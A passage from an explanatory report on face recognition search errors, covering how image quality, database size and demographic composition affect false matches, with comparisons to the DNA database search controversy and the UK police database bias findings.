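Most of the results above come from cooperative people facing a camera. In a 2026 summary, Grother said that a face search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. Even then, Grother made exceptions for cases such as twins and partly covered faces. An operator can choose its algorithm but often can't control the probe image.

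Ngan (2021), also of NIST, showed that the miss rate can depend heavily on the source of a photograph. Ngan ran one algorithm at one threshold against one gallery of 1.6 million people, with probes from different parts of the US border and immigration services. Every probe was taken within five years of the stored photograph. The miss rate ranged from 0.37% to 28.23% across the sources.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) directly compared the effects of image quality and gallery make-up in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. They built nine galleries of custody photographs. Some differed in the number of people, from 2,500 to 12,500, and others in the number of photographs per person, from one to four. They searched each gallery with four versions of the same probes: the originals, a blurred set, a set reduced to 18 by 18 pixels and a set reduced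 to 14 by 14, which leaves about five pixels between the eyes. For each of the 36 combinations, they tested how well a system could tell whether the person in the probe was enrolled in the gallery.

They tried three rules for deciding this:

- A **fixed threshold** of 0.495, which they chose using good photographs and then left alone, as most operators would.
- An **ideal threshold**, which they re-tuned for every combination so that the system wrongly rejected enrolled people as often as it wrongly accepted absent ones. No real operator could do this, because it requires knowing in advance which people are enrolled.
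- **Agreement among ten matchers.** The system treats a person as enrolled only if ten separately trained networks all put the same person first. The right person should come first for every network, while different networks should tend to pick different look-alikes.

These are the results for the gallery of 12,500 people:

| Rule | Probe | Enrolled people accepted | Absent people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
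| Fixed threshold | Original | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fixed threshold | 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 100% |
| Ideal threshold | Original | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Ideal threshold | 14 × 14 pixels | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| Ten matchers agree | Original | 100% | 93.9% |
| Ten matchers agree | 14 × 14 pixels | 33.2% | 98.4% |

The fixed threshold worked almost perfectly on good photographs, but on the worst ones it accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of enrolled people across all nine galleries. Gallery size did not cause this drop. The threshold accepted 0.9% of enrolled people in galleries of both 2,500 and 12,500, because adding strangers doesn't change the scores of correct matches.

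Re-tuning helped, but on the worst images even the best threshold was right only about two-thirds of the time. The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, and nearly all of that variation came from image quality. As the multiplication view predicts, it also rose slightly with the number of people, from 0.296 for 2,500 people to 0.322 for 12,500 on the worst images. An operator who raised the threshold as the gallery grew but ignored image quality would be correcting for the smaller problem.

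In this experiment, the fixed threshold almost never accepted an absent person, however bad the probe. But Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a stranger, and recommends keeping such images out of the system. Operators therefore can't assume that a bad photograph will simply fail to match.

The agreement rule was about as accurate overall as the ideal threshold on degraded images, and it needed no tuning. On the worst images, however, it missed many more enrolled people than the ideal threshold did and wrongly accepted far fewer people who weren't enrolled. When it accepted an enrolled person, it named the right one at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold. This is an advantage for police, who might arrest the person named.

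The rule did worse on good photographs. For about 6% of people not in the database, all ten matchers returned the same wrong person. This is an FPIR about 20 times the rate that NIST uses for its leaderboard. Using fewer matchers raises it further, to about 35% with only two.

Pangelinan and colleagues conclude that image quality mattered far more than gallery make-up, and their results clearly support this over the range they tested. With 12,500 people enrolled, going from the original photographs to the worst ones cut accuracy at the ideal threshold from 99.8% to 64.8%. With the original photographs, increasing enrollment from 2,500 people to 12,500 cut it by only 0.1 percentage points.

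But gallery size mattered more when the images were bad. On the worst probes, the same fivefold growth cut the ideal threshold's accuracy from 71.9% to 64.8%, and the share of enrolled people that the agreement rule accepted from 46.3% to 33.2%. NIST's largest custody gallery has 12 million people, almost a thousand times as many as the largest gallery in this study. Most of the ideal threshold's loss came between 2,500 and 5,000 people, so extrapolating to 12 million would be a guess, and Pangelinan and colleagues leave open whether image quality would still matter most at that scale. The study was also limited to photographs of Black men, artificial image damage, and ten matchers with the same design and training data.

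Agreement between matchers also may not remain a good safeguard in a much larger gallery. It became slightly safer as the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 people, because with more look-alikes the matchers were less likely to pick the same one. But in a gallery of millions, someone who isn't enrolled is more likely to have one look-alike so close that every matcher picks it. More varied matchers might not help in the most extreme case, identical twins. When Grother and colleagues enrolled one twin and searched for the other in 2018, algorithms from five developers each returned the wrong twin in at least 99% of searches.

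## The view that a larger database makes a match more trustworthy

A detective who already has a match needs to know the probability that the match is the right person, which is different from the FPIR. That probability can rise as a database grows, even while false alarms become more common, because a larger database is more likely to contain the culprit and each enrolled person who doesn't match is one fewer alternative suspect.

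### The probability that a match is correct

Let *c* be the chance that the culprit is enrolled, and assume that the system always finds an enrolled culprit. Then a share *c* of searches return the culprit. In the remaining 1 − *c*, the culprit is absent, and a share of those equal to the FPIR return only strangers. So when a search returns a match, the chance that the culprit is among the people returned is:

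P(correct) = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × FPIR)

Growth can raise both *c* and the FPIR, and whether a match becomes more trustworthy depends on which effect is stronger. Take an FMR of one in ten million and a culprit who is equally likely to be any of 10 million people. If 1 million of them are enrolled, *c* is 10%, and the binomial formula gives an FPIR of 9.5%. Out of 1,000 searches, 100 return the culprit and about 86 return only strangers, so a match is right about 54% of the time. The table compares this with two ways of enrolling 4 million more people.

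| People enrolled | Chance the culprit is enrolled | FPIR | Any match: culprit is among those returned | Exactly one match: it is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million possible culprits | 10% | 9.5% | 54% | 53% |
| 5 million possible culprits | 50% | 39% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 million possible culprits and 4 million people who could not be the culprit | 10% | 39% | 22% | 18% |

The two larger databases are the same size and have the same FPIR, which is four times the small database's. A match is more trustworthy in one of them than in the small database, and much less trustworthy in the other. A buyer who knows only a database's size and FPIR therefore can't tell whether its matches are more or less trustworthy than the small database's.

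Slooten and Meester (2012) show in *Forensic identification* that when a search returns one match, doubling the database makes that match more reliable if and only if it more than doubles the odds that the culprit is enrolled. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A database that grows by random sampling from the possible culprits always meets this condition. For example, going from 10% of them enrolled to 20% raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, which is 2.25 times as high.

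Police databases don't usually grow by random sampling. If they start with people convicted of serious crimes and later take in people arrested for minor ones, each person added later is less likely to be the culprit. In one of Slooten and Meester's examples, a DNA database of 100,000 people has a 20% chance of containing the culprit, and a single match is right 96% of the time. Expanding the database to 2 million people raises that chance to 50%, but one in six single matches then points to an innocent person. Per 1,000 cases, single matches identify about 409 culprits instead of 198, but they also single out about 82 innocent people instead of 8. Whether the expansion is an improvement depends on what happens to those 82 people.

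If the database keeps growing, reliability eventually recovers. Slooten and Meester also model a country of 20 million people in which the police first enrol the people more likely to be offenders. The odds that a single match is right are 105 to 1 with 50,000 people enrolled, fall to 20 to 1 with 5 million, and rise to 24 to 1 with 10 million. Once everyone is enrolled, nobody outside the database could be the source. A government partway through such an expansion could therefore see its matches become less reliable and still be right that a complete database would be better.

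### The DNA database controversy

Forensic statisticians have debated this question most fully for DNA. A DNA profile records genetic markers at a few places on the genome, called loci, so two people can share a profile even though their genomes differ. The match probability, *p*, is the chance that a randomly chosen, unrelated person has the profile found at the crime scene. It plays the same role as the FMR in face search.

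Police can use a DNA profile to check someone they already suspect, or they can run it through a database when they have no suspect. In 1992, a committee of the US National Research Council wanted to keep matches found by the second method from the jury. The laboratory would test the suspect at additional loci, and the prosecution could present only those results. *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), by a second committee of the Council, was more lenient and recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of people in the database. If a search of 1,000 people found a match to a profile shared by one person in a million, the jury would be given a figure of one in a thousand.

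The committee defended this rule with an analogy. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million, so an observer who sees this happen should suspect that the coins are biased. But if someone repeats the experiment often enough, 20 heads will probably turn up eventually even with fair coins, so the result no longer suggests bias. The committee saw a database search as a similar series of attempts.

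The statistician Anders Stockmarr reached the same correction in 1999 using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. When police test a single suspect, a match is certain if the suspect left the stain and has probability *p* otherwise, so the ratio is 1/*p*. Stockmarr objected that after a search, the hypothesis "this person left the stain" comes from the data that are supposed to test it. He preferred the hypothesis that someone in the database left the stain, which investigators could state before the search. For a database of *N* people with one match, its likelihood ratio is 1/(*Np*), so the evidence becomes weaker as the database grows.

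Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, had already argued the opposite. A single match found by searching a database, they wrote, is slightly stronger evidence than a match with an existing suspect, because the search has also eliminated other people. Their simplest example is a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person in it matches, and the laboratory made no mistake, that person left the stain. By the committee's reasoning, the match would prove nothing, because a search of such a database is certain to produce one.

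They also considered a case in which police already had a suspect whose DNA matched, then searched a database for anyone else with the same profile. If the search found nobody, the case against the suspect should be a little stronger. Under the committee's rule, it would be much weaker, so a defence lawyer could demand a search just to weaken the evidence.

The committee's coin analogy fails for a related reason. In it, there may be no biased coin, whereas somebody certainly left the stain. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, replaced it with a piggy bank known to contain one biased coin. A tester takes out a handful of coins and tosses each one 20 times. One coin lands heads every time, and the others land heads about half the time. The first is probably the biased coin, and the ordinary results from the others make this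 slightly more likely. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, likewise rejected the comparison with testing many hypotheses, because only one person can be the source.

Donnelly and Friedman found that if the database is larger than 1/*p*, Stockmarr's ratio is below one, so the only person who matched could present the match as evidence of innocence. The arithmetic is correct for Stockmarr's hypothesis, which is that the culprit is in the database. In a database that large, one would expect at least one match by chance, and another if the culprit were enrolled, so a single match suggests that the culprit is not there. But the match still makes it more likely than before that the person who matched is the culprit.

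The committee accepted that a search of the whole population should give a definitive answer. It also said that when a database covers much of the population, the analysis must account for that, but its rule has no term for this coverage.

### Two likelihood ratios, one probability

In the first row of the table, with 1 million of 10 million possible culprits enrolled and *p* at one in ten million, Balding and Donnelly's likelihood ratio is about 11 million and Stockmarr's is 10. The probability that the match is right depends on both the likelihood ratio and the prior odds it is multiplied by, which are the odds of the hypothesis before the DNA evidence. The two hypotheses have very different prior odds.

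| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person left the stain | 1 to 9,999,999 | about 11.1 million | 1.11 to 1 |
| Someone in the database left the stain | 1 to 9 | 10 | 1.11 to 1 |

Both give odds of 1.11 to 1, which is the 53% in the earlier table. They agree because, once exactly one person has matched, "someone in the database" can only mean that person. Philip Dawid objected to Stockmarr in 2001 that the two hypotheses are equivalent after the search but not before it, so the likelihood ratio for one cannot be applied to the other. Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps reached a similar conclusion in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003), and later argued that experts should explain the effect of prior odds whenever they report a likelihood ratio.

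Storvik and Egeland (2006), in *The DNA database search controversy revisited*, showed that the dispute wasn't really between two schools of statistics either. Stockmarr and the committee worried about how often a procedure leads to a false accusation, which is a natural question for statisticians who think in terms of long-run error rates. Storvik and Egeland calculated that rate over all searches, including the ones that find nobody, and got approximately *Np*. But a search that finds nobody puts nobody on trial. When they counted only searches with exactly one match, the rate of false accusations became

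(*M* − *N*)*p* / (1 + (*M* − *N*)*p*)

where *M* is the number of possible culprits. This is exactly the probability that Balding and Donnelly's approach gives for the suspect's innocence. It depends on *M* − *N*, the number of possible culprits whom nobody has tested, and so it falls as the database grows.

Balding and Donnelly's formula assumes that everyone in the database could be the culprit, so it doesn't cover the third database in the first table, where a single match is right only 18% of the time. About 35% of single matches are with one of the original million people, and these are right 53% of the time, just as before the expansion. The other 65% are with the 4 million newcomers and are always wrong. Their claim therefore still holds for any given suspect, provided that police know how likely that suspect was to be the culprit before the match. If police can't tell the newcomers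 from the original million, they have to treat every match as 18% likely to be right.

With modern DNA profiles, the choice of ratio often makes little practical difference. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) reports about 14 million convicted felons in the US national database. If the match probability is one in a trillion, a search of all of them has about one chance in 71,000 of producing a coincidental match. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) concludes that Balding is right when *Np* is far below one, as with DNA, and that Stockmarr's caution applies when it is far above one, as in surveillance that looks for people with a certain combination of traits. The size of *Np* is a useful test of when to worry, but the paper gives Stockmarr too much credit. When *Np* is large, a match is weak because the prior odds are low and there are many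 other matches, and Stockmarr's ratio still concerns the database, not the suspect.

Statisticians still disagree about what to tell a court. Kaye (2008), in *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects*, noted that courts were only beginning to face the problem, although the US database already held more than five million profiles. Forensic statisticians were debating it again in 2019. According to *Calculating the posterior odds from a single-match DNA database search* (2019), the prevailing view is that they should give courts the likelihood ratio, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the case. This is risky because a juror who hears "11 million" will probably not think of the 53% in the table above.

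### The Arizona matches

All of these calculations rely on the match probability being right. In 2001, Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, noticed that two felons in its database matched at nine of the 13 loci then in use, which seemed to show that the probability was badly wrong. The FBI put the odds of unrelated people sharing those markers at 1 in 113 billion, and one of the men was black and the other white, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI resists scrutiny of 'matches'* (2008).

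Bicka Barlow, a defence lawyer in San Francisco, came across a description of the finding a few years later. Barlow's client was accused of a rape and murder committed 20 years earlier because of a nine-locus match from a database search, and the prosecutor put the odds of a coincidence as low as 1 in 108 trillion. Barlow obtained a court order for a full search of the Arizona database. Among about 65,000 felons, the search found 122 pairs who matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at 11 and one at 12. The pairs who matched at 11 and 12 loci turned out to be relatives.

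These results alarmed people because juries had been hearing that such coincidences practically never happened. A Harvard expert testified that same year about having seen only one nine-locus match, between two brothers. Since 2000, the FBI had treated some profiles as essentially unique, and some laboratories had stopped telling jurors that a coincidental match was possible.

The birthday problem explains most of the matches. Troyer's search compared all 65,000 people with one another, which makes about 2.1 billion pairs. It counted a match at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine from 13, so there were about 1.5 trillion opportunities for a coincidence. Even if each had only a 1 in 113 billion chance, about 13 matches would be expected, and many combinations of markers are more common than that. Steven Myers, an analyst at the California Department of Justice, calculated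 that about 100 of the 144 matches were to be expected by chance.

A criminal investigation compares the database with only one profile, the one from the stain. If a stain yields nine particular markers with a match probability of 1 in 113 billion, the chance that anyone in a database of 65,000 shares them by coincidence is less than one in a million. So a match to the stain can still be very strong evidence against one person, even if a database contains 144 matching pairs.

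That still leaves about 44 pairs unexplained. Relatives in the database could account for them, but outsiders couldn't check. DNA-VIEW's *Arizona DNA Database Matches* explains that the laboratory had released only a list of matches and identification codes, not the profiles themselves. Laurence Mueller, a biologist at the University of California, Irvine, tried to reproduce the counts with models that included relatives and partly separate subpopulations, but the models matched the counts only under a narrow range of assumptions.

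The FBI made matters worse by resisting further tests. According to the Los Angeles Times, the head of its DNA database unit called the results "misleading" and "meaningless", and urged states to oppose similar searches. Courts in Illinois and Maryland ordered them anyway. Illinois found 903 pairs matching at nine or more loci among about 220,000 profiles. Maryland found 32 among fewer than 30,000, including three pairs that matched at all 13 loci. Those three pairs were most likely duplicates, identical twins or brothers, but Maryland never investigated. In *Trawling DNA Databases for Partial Matches*, Kaye judged that critics had exaggerated the discrepancies and that new research would probably find no unknown flaw, but still recommended opening the databases to researchers.

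Relatives matter more in a real case than the small number of unexplained pairs suggests. Slooten and Meester give an example in which a profile has a match probability of one in 10 million, but the suspect has three brothers who might also have committed the crime, each with a one in 1,000 chance of sharing the profile. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 million to 2,000. A larger database can help here, because if the brothers are enrolled too, the search either rules them out or shows that one of them also matches.

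### What carries over to face search

The formula for the probability that a match is correct applies to faces as well as DNA. As the previous section described, the best current face recognition algorithms can search 12 million people with an FPIR of 0.003 and miss almost nobody, if the photographs are good. If one search in ten is for someone who is enrolled, about 97% of searches that return a match include the right person. But if only one search in 1,000 is for an enrolled person, as might happen when a camera scans a crowd, the figure is about 25%. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use a vendor's test results alone to judge how far to trust a match.

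The argument that a search eliminates rivals is weaker for faces than for DNA. A DNA profile that clearly differs from the stain excludes a person almost completely, but a low face score doesn't, because the stored photograph may be old or the probe blurred. Suppose that all 10 million possible culprits are enrolled in a face database, the FMR is one in ten million, and the system misses 8% of the people it should find. With error-free DNA, a single match in a complete database would certainly be right. In this face database, about 8% of single matches are wrong, because the system has missed the culprit and matched a stranger instead. Enrolling more people cannot remove that error, since every possible culprit is already enrolled.

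Balding and Donnelly's argument also depends on exactly one match, whereas a face search often returns a list of candidates. Slooten and Meester's companion paper, *Forensic Identification: Database Likelihood Ratios and Familial DNA Searching* (2012), covers this situation in the context of DNA searches for relatives. Each person in the database gets a likelihood ratio, and an exact DNA match is the special case in which one person's ratio is 1/*p* and everyone else's is zero. A candidate's weight is their likelihood ratio multiplied by their prior probability. To get the probability that a candidate is the right person, their weight is divided by the sum of everyone's weights and the prior probability that the right person isn't enrolled.

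In the earlier example of a database of 1 million possible culprits, a lone candidate with a likelihood ratio of 10 million has a 53% chance of being the culprit. If a second candidate scores equally well, each has a 34% chance, and if five do, each has a 17% chance. Adding people to a face database tends to produce more of these close competitors. A place on a fixed-length candidate list is very weak evidence by itself, because the list is full even when the culprit isn't in the database.

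Face search also has no equivalent of the match probability that an expert can calculate for each DNA case. Geneticists estimate how common each marker is and multiply the estimates, though 44 pairs in Arizona remained in dispute even with that calculation. A face algorithm produces only a score. An FMR measured on sharp portraits of unrelated people could make a match with a blurred frame from a shop's camera seem far more reliable than it is.

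Police would normally look for other evidence before arresting anyone, and for DNA this is a good safeguard. Balding and Donnelly compare a case where a shaky eyewitness identifies a suspect and a DNA test then confirms it with one where a DNA search finds the suspect and the eyewitness comes later. They argue that a jury should treat the two cases alike, provided the two kinds of evidence are independent. An eyewitness and a DNA test usually are, because sharing genetic markers at a few loci doesn't make two strangers look alike. But a face search picks out people because they look like the culprit, so an eyewitness who then recognises the suspect may only be confirming the resemblance. The larger the database, the closer that resemblance is likely to be, even when the suspect is innocent.

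## Which groups bear the added false matches

A person's closest look-alikes in a large gallery are usually people of the same sex, a similar age and a similar ethnic background. Adding people to the gallery therefore causes false matches mainly in searches for people like them. If most of the people added belong to one group, that group's FPIR can rise far above other groups', even if the algorithm performs equally well across groups in one-to-one tests.

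### A false match rate for each pair of groups

The formula FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N uses one FMR for everybody. NIST replaces that single rate with a matrix that has a separate FMR for each pair of groups. FMR_AA is the rate of false matches between two different people from group A, and FMR_AB is the rate between someone from A and someone from B. The gallery's composition vector lists the number of people enrolled from each group, written *n*_A, *n*_B and so on.

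For a non-mated search for someone in group *i*, the same multiplication with a separate FMR for each group gives:

FPIR_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j)

The symbol ∏_j means the product of the terms for all groups *j*. When the result is small, it is close to the sum of FMR_ij × *n*_j over all groups.

Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is one in 10 million within group A and within group B, and one in 100 million between them. A one-to-one test would find no difference between A and B.

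| People in the gallery | FPIR for group A | FPIR for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 from each group | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 2.5 million from each group | 24% | 24% |
| 4.5 million from A, 500,000 from B | 37% | 9% |

The third gallery is the first plus 4 million people from A. Members of B also get more false alarms, because they sometimes match people in A, but members of A now get four times as many per search. If the operator searches for both groups equally often, the overall FPIR is 23%, slightly lower than with balanced growth, so an operator who monitors only the overall rate would not notice the difference between the groups.

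Searching one group more often than the other can widen the gap further. If 900 of every 1,000 non-mated searches are for members of A, the third gallery produces about 329 false alarms for A and 9 for B.

Searching only the probe's own group would not help much. It would cut B's rate to about 5% but leave A's at 36%, so the gap would widen. Drozdowski and colleagues also expect the watchlist imbalance effect to persist when software narrows searches this way.

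### Why irises and faces differ

John Howard and colleagues, whose work NIST builds on, distinguish two simple patterns the matrix can have. Under **broad homogeneity**, the FMR is the same for any two people, whatever groups they belong to. Everyone then has the same FPIR, and the gallery's composition doesn't affect it. NIST says this is widely thought to hold for irises and fingerprints.

Under **narrow homogeneity**, false matches happen only within groups, at the same rate in each. A group's FPIR then depends only on how many of its own members the gallery contains. Face recognition is closer to this pattern.

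Narrow homogeneity produces fewer false alarms for the same FMR, because most of the gallery can't be mistaken for the probe. With an FMR of one in 10 million and a gallery of 500,000 people from each of two groups, the FPIR is about 4.9% under narrow homogeneity and 9.5% under broad. An operator might still prefer the broad pattern, because they could tighten the threshold to lower the rate and wouldn't have to worry about who joins the gallery.

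Faces don't fit the narrow pattern exactly. For example, NIST found significant numbers of false matches between males and females aged 12 to 20, and rates within groups can differ greatly. An operator therefore needs the whole matrix of false match rates, within and between groups, to predict how growth will affect each group. The formula also fails for algorithms that stabilise their highest wrong scores. NIST found that this stabilisation can also reduce differences between groups.

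### The person searched for and the person returned

FPIR measures the risk to the person in the probe image. It is the right measure for a street camera or a boarding gate, where a false match gets that person stopped. But when police search with a still image of an unknown suspect, a false match mainly harms someone in the gallery, who may come under investigation.

The same matrix gives the risk to people in the gallery, but this calculation doesn't use the composition vector. Each search for a member of group *i* has a chance FMR_ij of falsely matching a given enrolled member of group *j*, whether the gallery holds a thousand other people or 10 million. In the two-group example, suppose police run a million non-mated searches, 900,000 of them for members of A. Each enrolled member of A can expect 0.091 false matches, and each enrolled member of B 0.019, about a fifth as many.

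With a fixed threshold and no limit on the length of the candidate list, growth exposes newly enrolled people to the risk of false matches and raises the FPIR for everyone who resembles them. It doesn't increase the risk to people who were already enrolled. Their risk increases with the number of searches, particularly searches for people like them.

### Experiments with unbalanced galleries

Drozdowski and colleagues tested the effect of gallery composition using MORPH, a public set of face photographs often used in research. They kept about 13,000 people whose pictures roughly met passport standards and removed twins, duplicates and wrongly labelled images. They used ArcFace, an open-source face recognition system, to search galleries that were balanced between the sexes or were 75% or 90% one sex.

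In one-to-one comparisons, the FMR was almost four times as high between women as between men, and about a tenth as high between the sexes as within them. The table compares the study's results with what NIST's formula gives for round numbers, with the FMR for women set at four times the men's and the FMR between the sexes at a tenth of the men's.

| Gallery | Women's FPIR divided by men's, from the formula | Result of the experiment |
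|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 19 | Women's much higher |
| 75% women | 9 | Women's much higher |
| Balanced | 3.7 | Women's higher |
| 75% men | 1.4 | Nearly equal |
| 90% men | 0.5 | Men's higher |

The algorithm was worse at telling women apart in every row, but men had the higher FPIR in the last row. With these round numbers, the two rates would be equal in a gallery that was about 81% men. If a gallery went from 75% to 90% men as it grew, the group with the higher FPIR would therefore change from women to men.

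Drozdowski and colleagues' version of the formula somewhat overestimated the FPIR, probably because false matches cluster on certain probes. But it predicted the ratio between the sexes' FPIRs very accurately, so an operator could use it to forecast which group will be worse off when the reference population's composition changes. The experiment covered only two groups, one algorithm and about 13,000 people, so a forecast for millions would be less certain.

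*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* used MORPH to study a different error, in which the right person is in the gallery but a stranger scores higher. The paper uses "FPIR" for the rate of this error, whereas NIST's FPIR covers only people who aren't enrolled.

The groups ranked differently in one-to-one comparison and in search. In one-to-one comparison at a single threshold, white men had the lowest false match rate, followed by Black men, white women and Black women. In searches, Black men had the best results because they had the largest gap between correct scores and the highest wrong scores. For ArcFace, this gap was about 10 standard deviations for Black men, 8.5 for white men, 7.3 for white women and 6.9 for Black women.

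The groups had different numbers of people and photographs, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 2,797 people from each group and one stored photograph per person. Most of the difference between the sexes remained, but the difference between the two groups of women nearly disappeared. Differences between groups in an unbalanced gallery can therefore partly reflect how many people from each group are enrolled.

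The researchers then degraded the probes. Blur lowered the scores of correct matches but hardly changed those of wrong matches. With ArcFace and the heaviest blur, the top match was the wrong person in more than 1% of searches for both Black and white women. Reducing the probes to 28 by 28 pixels raised this above 10%. The differences between men and women were much larger than those between Black and white people of the same sex.

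The study kept gallery size fixed as image quality fell, so it doesn't show what a larger gallery would add. But a larger gallery raises the highest wrong scores and blur lowers the correct ones, so when both happen, errors should rise first in the groups that start with the smallest gap between those scores.

### What NIST found in 2019

Researchers had published almost nothing about group differences in one-to-many search until NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers in 2019. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, false positive rates were higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and accuracy varied widely between algorithms.

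NIST used custody photographs and galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people for its searches, without changing their natural demographic mix. This keeps the galleries realistic but makes the evidence very uneven across groups. A NIST annex lists 158,845 non-mated searches for white men and only 1,244 for Asian women. At an FPIR of one in 1,000, these would produce about 159 false alarms for white men and about one for Asian women, which is too few to reveal much about the error rate for Asian women.

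The Security Industry Association, a trade body, replied that the numbers were less alarming than they seemed. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, but neither exceeded 0.1%. The association adds that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, and that weak ones are less likely to reach customers.

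A false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% for Black women may well be acceptable for checking a traveller against one passport, but not for searching a gallery. In a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group as the probe, it gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 63%, compared with 9.5% for white men, whose FMR is 0.01%. An operator would use a much stricter threshold for searches, but if the tenfold ratio persisted there, they would have to set the threshold for the worst-affected group or accept that its members get more false alarms.

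### The UK's national police database

UK police can search about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database and run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the search algorithm, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that the laboratory recruited 401 volunteers and ran 3,513 searches with their photographs in the gallery and 3,914 without. The gallery held about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. This table shows each group's FPIR at four thresholds.

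| Group | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The gallery was balanced, so its composition can't explain these gaps. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms for every group but made the rates more unequal in relative terms. Black women's false positive identification rate was about nine times white men's at a threshold of 0.70 and 24 times at 0.75.

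At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false alarms, but the inequality was now in the misses. The system missed 17% of the Black men in the gallery and 1% of the Asian men. The laboratory considers a miss much less serious than a false alarm for the person in the probe, because the system treats that person as someone without a stored photograph.

Many news reports said that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, which is the comparison at 0.80. This ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer caused all of the false positives among white women. But the gap is real, because the difference between white volunteers and the other two ethnic groups was far too large to be chance.

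Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, long before the public did, and ordered forces to use a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision the following month.

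Those lost leads could have been mostly false matches or mostly correct ones. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 eliminated all the false matches and lost only about 8% of the correct ones. But police often search with poor images, whose correct matches have low scores, so they probably lost a larger share of correct matches. The only way to find out is to check which of the lost leads were correct.

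The Home Office and police chiefs wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. The Home Office says the algorithm finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups are large.

### From the test gallery to the real one

The national database has about 100 times as many images as the test gallery and a very different mix of people. If its composition matches the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, it contains about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and about 13 million images of white men, more than 400 times as many.

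If comparisons are independent and false matches happen only within groups, Black women's FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 9.9% in the test to about 49% in the national database. White men had no false alarms at that threshold, but the laboratory probably ran only about 800 non-mated searches for them. It could easily have missed a true rate of 0.1% or 0.2%, which would become about 35% or 58% in the national database under the same assumptions. So the test shows that the algorithm confuses Black women with one another much more often than it does white men, but not which group has the higher FPIR in the database that police search.

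The laboratory also estimated who would appear as a candidate, which matters more in this kind of search. It counted the top candidates in non-mated searches at a threshold of 0.70, first with equal numbers of probes from each group and then with probes weighted to match arrests. The gallery was balanced in both cases.

| Group | Share of false top candidates, equal probes | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, probes matching arrests |
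|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, since white men go from the smallest share of false candidates to the largest. But the last two columns still show the algorithm's bias. Black women account for 1% of the probes and 9% of the false top candidates, while white men account for 69% of the probes and 29% of the false top candidates.

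### The official response

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, met regularly with the Home Office and police but learned of the bias only days before the test results came out. The ICO called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the police seemed to have deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

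The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users were searching with blurred images. Police had also kept custody images they should have deleted, so some people were at risk of a false match only because police still held their photographs.

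A week earlier, the government had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Parliament's Home Affairs Committee then opened an inquiry into police technology. Its announcement, *New inquiry* (2026), notes that attempts to modernise the Police National Database had been abandoned because they failed to meet standards for time, cost and quality.

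### Do better algorithms close the gap?

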